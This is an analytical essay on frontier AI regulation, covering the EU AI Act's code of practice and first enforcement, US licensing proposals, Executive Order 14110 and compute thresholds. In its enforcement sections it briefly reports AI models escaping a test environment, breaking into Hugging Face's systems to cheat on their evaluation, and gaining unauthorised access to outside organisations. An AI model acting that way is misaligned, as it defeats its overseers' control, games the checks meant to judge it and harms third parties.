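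The code goes further than a company's own policy mainly by requiring more disclosure to outsiders. Signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of confirming it. They must keep a log of changes and reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and the reassessment must cover any failures to follow it. Before each release, they must also send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

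Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. Evaluators can also see the model's chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem), if it has one. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

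### Who signed and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 in September, after eight names were removed and one was added. The list gives no reasons for the changes, but none of the eight was a large developer. Anthropic and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha were still on it.

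Google signed the code with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in July 2025 that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly concerned about trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

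Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code is voluntary and cannot add to Meta's legal duties, but his objection has some force in practice because officials will probably compare any alternative method with the code. The major Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list of signatories.

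### Who decides what the code means

The chapter leaves many important judgements to the companies. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides how large a safety margin is "appropriate" and chooses which attackers its security should be able to stop. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one could accept the risk and the other reject it, and both might have followed the procedure. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warned about this kind of discretion.

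The drafters tried to limit that freedom. Signatories must justify their tiers and criteria to the AI Office, and they must have tiers for the risks that the code specifies. Their evaluation methods must be at least state of the art, so a method that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. The code's commitments are also to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and in line with guidance from the AI Office.

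The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but that the Commission will follow their interpretation when it enforces the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies can make the code mean whatever they like. It is less convincing on acceptable risk, since neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical level. Requiring companies to follow the state of the art also helps less when the few companies covered largely determine it. In practice, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough technical staff to read a company's justification, repeat some of the tests and reject its conclusion.

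### From a request for information to a fine

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, four more pages of the European Commission's edition, set out the enforcement procedure. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion has released a model with systemic risk, and security researchers complain that it helps intruders break into hospital networks.

The AI Office would probably talk to the developer first. The European Commission describes its technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". If a dialogue doesn't settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

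If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can ask for access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other means, including access to its source code.

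If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, for example by blocking certain prompts. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Even a recall cannot reliably remove every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

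The developer can also offer voluntary commitments. If the Commission considers them good enough, it can close the case and make them binding and enforceable against that company.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, hear its reply, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €120 million for this developer and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

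The four grounds for a fine are breaking the main duties, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a measure. A developer with a safe model could therefore still be fined for misleading the AI Office about it.

### What the 2026 amending law changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026 postponed parts of the Act shortly before enforcement against model providers was due to begin. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained that standards for high-risk systems were late and that member states had been slow to set up their own supervision. Both delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

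The law delayed the main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. It also gave providers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). It relaxed the duty to train staff in the use of AI but banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

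The duties on models stayed in force. The Commission's edition of the Act labels passages that the amending law added or changed, and Article 53 and the articles on information requests, evaluations, measures and fines have no such labels. The enforcement powers also took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. An older transition period covers models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Hill notes in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the rules become enforceable for those models only after two years.

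The code may help to explain the difference. Model providers had a document to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The code therefore gave lawmakers one less reason to postpone the model providers' duties, even though relying on a code had looked like a concession to industry in 2023.

### The first four months of enforcement

The EU unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. In late July, days before the powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the models used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their evaluation.

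On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", which he considered misleading. The AI Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models were covered, prepared their documentation, and signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

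The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream companies. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for a whistleblower channel a year earlier.

The Commission publicly confirmed the requests, which went to more than 30 providers, on 1 September. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives that as the date they were sent, probably because of the announcement. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), one set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed away from the voluntary dialogues or had not published a training summary.

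The Commission spoke more sharply that month. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Critics doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to follow this up. In July 2025 the chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. The article predicted that a team of 36 would act on complaints and choose its cases rather than supervise every company systematically.

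By October the criticism had become a political dispute within the EU. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported complaints about the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and favours strong enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

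The complaint about staffing is stronger than the complaint about speed. Three weeks is a short time to send formal questions to more than 30 companies. But a team of 36 has roughly one person per company, and testing a frontier model takes much more work than writing to its developer. The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, though it still needs staff who can judge their results.

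The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report of 14 October, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

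Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company whose model escaped during internal testing could argue that the Act doesn't apply. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The answer may depend on whether the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the market.

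The rules of procedure are still incomplete. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which concerns proceedings about AI systems, broadly supports the limitation periods but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

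In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. As far as public reports show, by early December the Commission had not fined a developer or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

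## US federal efforts: licensing proposals in Congress and the reporting order

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. No US federal statute gives any authority a similar power over AI models, although the head of OpenAI proposed such a power to Congress in May 2023.

### A developer asks for a licensing agency

At the Senate hearing of 16 May, Sam Altman recommended three measures. A new agency would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. Those standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit companies and their models against the standards.

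Gary Marcus wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy took much the same position in Brussels six months later.

Altman's proposal attracted a lot of attention because companies seldom ask the government to make them apply for permission. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the proposed agency's rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to send the senators recommendations for who could run it.

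### What senators and witnesses assumed

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines which ideas about AI the participants shared in this hearing and the five that followed it in the same subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. All six were titled "Oversight of AI". In about 15 hours of testimony, 21 witnesses discussed subjects ranging from licensing to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

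Leach found three such ideas and argues that senators adopted them from industry witnesses. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that future tools might help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. Two months later, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses", including curing cancer, and left out the qualification.

Many participants also treated AI development as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and did not expect anyone to pause it. Leach also identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote American values and that regulation must protect their lead. Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. In Leach's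 view, such ideas made existing harms seem acceptable for the sake of future benefits, and made strict rules seem either impossible or un-American.

The study is a useful record of what people at the hearings took for granted, but it is weaker evidence that industry gave senators these ideas. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, four months before Dally did. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese and democratic values at the same hearing, almost a year before Gupta testified. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's list assigns only eight of the 21 to that category alone, and another five have past or present ties to it. Leach also gives no count of how often each idea came up.

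Whatever his motives, Altman asked for an agency that could take away his own company's licence, and in September Blumenthal proposed the strictest plan of the year. These proposals are hard to reconcile with Leach's conclusion that neither man was willing to consider rules that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced their framework, an outline for a future bill, on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces all five paragraphs of the framework in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

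The senators proposed a single licensing regime for developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and developers of models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The AI Act instead sets separate duties for each group.

To get a licence, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. OpenAI, for example, would have had to satisfy the regulator that it tested each new version of GPT before release and had a system for reporting harm afterwards.

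An independent oversight body would have made the licensing decisions. It could have audited applicants and shared enforcement with other authorities, possibly including state attorneys general. It would also have monitored AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, and the "revolving door" between the regulator and industry.

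These conditions concern what a company does, and the framework sets no result that a model must achieve. A developer could test a model thoroughly, find that it gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, and still meet the condition of having a testing programme. The senators presumably expected the oversight body to refuse a licence in that case, but they gave no grounds for refusal. They also didn't specify how long a licence would last or whether each new model would need its own.

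The oversight body could also have taken action against a company whose model breached people's privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm, and the victims could have sued the company themselves. Crowell & Moring expected in *Oversight of AI* that this right to sue could lead to a wave of litigation. The text does not make a licence a defence, so a company might have had to pay damages for a model that the oversight body had approved.

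Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. This provision of a 1996 law protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. It is uncertain whether the protection extends to answers that a chatbot composes itself.

The framework's disclosure rules went further than those later adopted in the EU's Act. Developers would have had to inform users and companies deploying their models about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would have received the data they needed to evaluate a model's performance, and a public database would have listed serious incidents. The rest of the framework covered export controls and consumer rights, including a right to human review when AI is used in important decisions.

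### Should developers need a licence?

The main argument for licensing is that it makes a developer present its case before release. Otherwise, a regulator has to discover a problem after release and then prove it, usually with less information than the developer has. That matters most when the harm is hard to undo, for example when a developer publishes a model that people can download and copy. A rich company may also worry more about losing the right to operate than about a fine. Congress already requires companies to get approval before they sell new medicines or run nuclear power plants. In June 2023, CSET's executive director told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

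One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that new drugs go through clinical trials, whose methods researchers have refined for decades, before a company can sell them. In 2023 nobody had an equally reliable way to tell whether a language model was safe, so a licensing body would have had to rely on immature tests. Supporters could reasonably answer that a regulator creates demand for better tests and can tighten its conditions as they arrive. But in the first years a licence might have given the public more confidence than the tests justified.

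Critics also feared that licences would protect the market leaders. A start-up may run out of money paying for the lawyers, testers and months of delay that OpenAI can afford. A licensed company also has the experience that officials need when they write the tests for its future competitors. Critics were more suspicious because OpenAI had itself suggested licensing.

The usual way to protect small companies is to license only the most capable models, because anyone who can pay to train one can also pay for compliance. Altman told the senators that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models, researchers" working at a smaller scale. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was broader and would have required a licence even from a small company that made facial recognition software. Their conflict-of-interest rules would also have left room for company influence.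 An honest official with no shares in OpenAI might still have adopted OpenAI's test because no other existed.

Licensing was also difficult to apply to open models such as Llama 2, which Meta released for download in July 2023. Licensing depends on the developer being able to keep monitoring a model, report incidents and stop offering it if something goes wrong, but Meta could not do this for copies on other people's computers. Defenders of open models therefore worried that a licence requirement would in practice ban such models.

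Advocates of licensing could reply that an irreversible release especially needs a check beforehand, and that a regulator could approve an open model that passed. That reply is persuasive as applied to the original developer, but it does not cover later changes by others, which can remove a licensed model's safeguards. The framework does not mention such changes.

The framework's vagueness was a problem. CSET pointed out that the government would have to define the key elements of a licensing system before it could license anyone. The word "sophisticated" could have covered one model or fifty. An outline can be less precise than a statute, but a bill that kept this wording would have invited lawsuits. Although Congress often lets an agency settle the details, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic importance.

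### Schumer's closed forums and a lighter bill

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had more influence than Blumenthal or Hawley over which bills reached a vote. On 21 June 2023 he presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, a list of goals that included security, accountability, explainable systems and innovation. It did not propose a licence or an agency. Schumer thought ordinary hearings, where each senator has a few minutes for questions, were too slow for the subject. He planned a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead.

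Nine forums took place between September and December. The first, on 13 September, was a closed meeting of Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer reported that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. Agreeing committed the executives to little, because he had not asked what the rules should contain. Hawley did not attend and criticised the decision to take advice from the largest technology companies in private.

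Closed meetings may help people speak frankly and help senators admit what they don't understand. But outsiders have the participants' written statements and no full transcript, so they cannot study these meetings as Leach studied the public hearings. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for much more spending on AI research and left most of the legislation to Senate committees.

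John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, took a third approach in the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which they introduced on 15 November 2023.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Thune–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Outline | Complete bill |
| What triggers the duties | A sophisticated general-purpose model, or a high-risk use | Use in important decisions, such as hiring or credit, or in critical areas, such as infrastructure |
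| Check on the riskiest systems | Licence from the regulator | Certification by the company itself, against federal standards |
| Supervisor | New independent body | Department of Commerce |

With self-certification, a company checks its own system against the standards and declares that the system complies. This bill would have required self-certification from the maker of software that controls a power grid, but it would not have required OpenAI to certify GPT-4 merely because the model was powerful. The bill resembled the Commission's original plan for the AI Act in basing this requirement on how a system is used rather than how powerful it is.

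### How Executive Order 14110 compelled reports

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October without waiting for Congress. The order addressed dangers ranging from fraud and discrimination to threats to national security. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 placed a duty on private companies.

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries that matter to defence and sets penalties for companies that refuse. The Commerce Department had long used the act to survey manufacturers. Section 4.2 of the order gave the department 90 days to require information from AI developers as well.

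The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations decided which models counted. A developer had to report on:

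- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could use to run it), and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, another name for adversarial testing, and what the company had done about the problems they found.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had run no tests therefore had no results to report until then, although the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, refers to "testing and reporting requirements".

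Several of these items also appear in the pledges that seven companies made to the White House on 21 July. The companies promised to test their models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, to protect unreleased weights, and to share information about risks with governments. Section 4.2 made part of the promise to share information legally binding. Developers above the threshold had to report their test results and security measures, although the tests and measures themselves remained voluntary.

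Some of the order's content probably came from the pledge, since self-replication was not a common topic of regulation in 2023. But White House officials had negotiated the pledge and also worked on the order, so the shared topics may have come from them as much as from the companies.

The order gave officials no power to refuse permission for a model or to halt one. A developer could have reported that its model gave detailed help with a biological weapon, released the model the next day and still complied with section 4.2. Officials could have warned other agencies or put pressure on the company, but the order set no minimum safety standard for them to enforce. The American procedure went no further than requiring information, which is the first step in the EU's enforcement procedure.

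### The draft rule and the revocation

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. A permanent system required a regulation, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that September. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added AI developers to the bureau's existing rules for industrial surveys.

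According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a developer above the threshold would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of its relevant activities, including its plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent it questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) reports that the answers would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-team tests. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

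Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* reports that the bureau expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies". Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties. The law firm expected a final version within months.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the bureau had completed the rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could restore the reporting duty with another order.

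The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI expands voluntary oversight of frontier models for national security but does not require licensing or approval before release. In under three years, sharing safety information with the federal government had gone from voluntary to legally required and back to voluntary.

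### Why no proposal of 2023 became law

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became a bill. Blumenthal told a Connecticut newspaper that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but the year ended without one. In 2025, the two senators introduced a bill on advanced AI that replaced the proposed licensing body with a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for testing before release.

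Schumer's timetable also made a law in 2023 unlikely, because his forums continued into December and senators who wanted to hear all of them had a reason to wait. Any law needed support from both parties, since Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to proceed. The House also had no speaker for three weeks in October and could do almost no business until it elected one.

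The parties agreed that rules were needed but not on what those rules should be. Some senators who supported AI legislation wanted a new regulator, while others preferred self-certification. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass a separate, very short bill that he and Blumenthal had written on Section 230. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

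A lack of urgency among the leaders who control the Senate's schedule probably did at least as much to stop licensing as the strictness of any one proposal. Even the much lighter Thune–Klobuchar bill, which had sponsors from both parties, did not pass. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate and expired with that Congress in January 2025.

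### The FRONTIER Act of 2026

The leading federal bill on frontier developers in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must also hire an outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The government would license these organisations rather than the developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate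 safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the assessors wide discretion. Unlike Biden's order, the bill would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could do so provisionally for 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding, and the developer could appeal to a court. The bill would also override some state laws on frontier AI.

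The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend it, and wanted to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift", in a collection of praise selected by the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan (*What They're Saying*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)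 found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were again pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, three years after publishing their framework.

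## Using training compute to decide which developers are covered

A law aimed at frontier developers needs a test to identify them. The AI Act and Executive Order 14110 both used training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the Act's stricter duties and 10²⁶ for the order's reporting duty.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator that wants to see safety tests before a model's release must know early which models to watch. Developers plan a model's training compute in advance, because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. In 2023 nobody could reliably predict which dangerous abilities a planned model would have, so a legal test based on abilities could have been applied only once the model existed.

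Compute was also a reasonable guide to capability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, explains that pretraining took up 90–99% of training compute when the Act was drafted. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. More compute meant larger models and more data, which consistently produced stronger models. But compute was a less reliable guide to any single ability. Researchers could forecast how well a larger model would predict text, but not whether it could find flaws in software.

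### From a July 2023 paper to two legal limits

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes an appendix on how a law might define frontier models. One of several options it discusses is to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP", as potentially dangerous. The paper makes no definite recommendation. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers.

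They liked the method because it was simple and objective and could be applied before training began. They estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone, so the method would also spare small developers. Its main drawback, in their view, was that better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to new models' benchmark results, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

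EU negotiators considered limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. GPT-3, a model from 2020, used about 300 times the lowest limit. The highest, in Spain's text of November 2023, would probably have left the upper tier empty at first, because outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The final limit was 10²⁵, so the strictest duties applied to GPT-4, the best-known model of the day.

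Biden's order appeared less than four months after the paper and used its example figure of 10²⁶, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The shared figure is fairly weak evidence that researchers, including company staff, supplied part of the order's text. 10²⁶ was also the first power of ten above the compute used for the largest models then known, so officials who wanted to cover only the next generation could have chosen it on their own.

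### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations for each parameter.

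| Model | Calculation | Operations | EU limit (10²⁵) | US order's limit (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Under | Under |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Over | Under |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Over | Over |

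The first two rows correspond to Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The third is an invented example.

A regulator can check a developer's figure for training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶.

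The formula can mislead when applied to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU limit. The correct calculation counts only the active ones and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the limit.

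The formula also covers only training on a fixed body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and the compute other models use to write training data for the model. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can therefore underestimate the total compute.

### The EU presumption and a fixed cut-off

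The AI Act applies its upper tier to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have these capabilities.

The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model in the table would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit, or of learning that the model would pass it. In the notification, the developer could argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. For example, it might show that inefficient training had left the model far behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejected the argument, the extra duties would apply.

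The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used for training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously it can act;
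- its reach in the EU, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

A developer that disagrees with its designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, for instance because algorithms have improved, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

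A fixed cut-off of 10²⁶ operations covers a model trained with 10.1 × 10²⁵ but not one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵, however similar they are. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses this cut-off. According to the National Law Review, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, but it can't make them itself. Biden's order was more flexible because the Commerce Department could replace the figure with its own technical definition. However, the order didn't give developers a right to rebut their classification or give officials a list of criteria for adding a particular model.

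With a fixed threshold, a university laboratory that uses far less compute knows without legal advice that the law doesn't apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues thought such clear exemptions were crucial for small and academic developers. In the EU, a start-up below the threshold can still face designation, but only if its model is about as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. This uncertainty seems a reasonable trade-off for being able to correct a number that legislators chose in 2023.

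### How the limits have aged

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate had held since Biden's order, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need less than 5 × 10²³ by October 2026, a twentieth of the EU limit. At the same rate, the tenfold gap between the EU and US limits amounts to about fifteen months of progress. This is a crude calculation because the rate will differ between capabilities and may not stay constant, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed limit outdated within a few years.

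Evidence from a frontier developer now supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶.

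Kaplan's disclosure is a serious problem for a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If Biden's order were still in force with its original limit, Anthropic would not have had to report its test results for most of the year's Claude models. A law that covers a whole company once it trains one model above the limit would work better, but only if the company has such a model. The disclosure is less of a problem for the EU's limit of 10²⁵, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still be several times above that limit.

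The EU limit may also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A count in the hundreds would be a heavy load for the AI Office's team of 36. The forecast may be too high, because it depends on public estimates of training compute, and Kaplan writes that those estimates have typically been too high for Claude.

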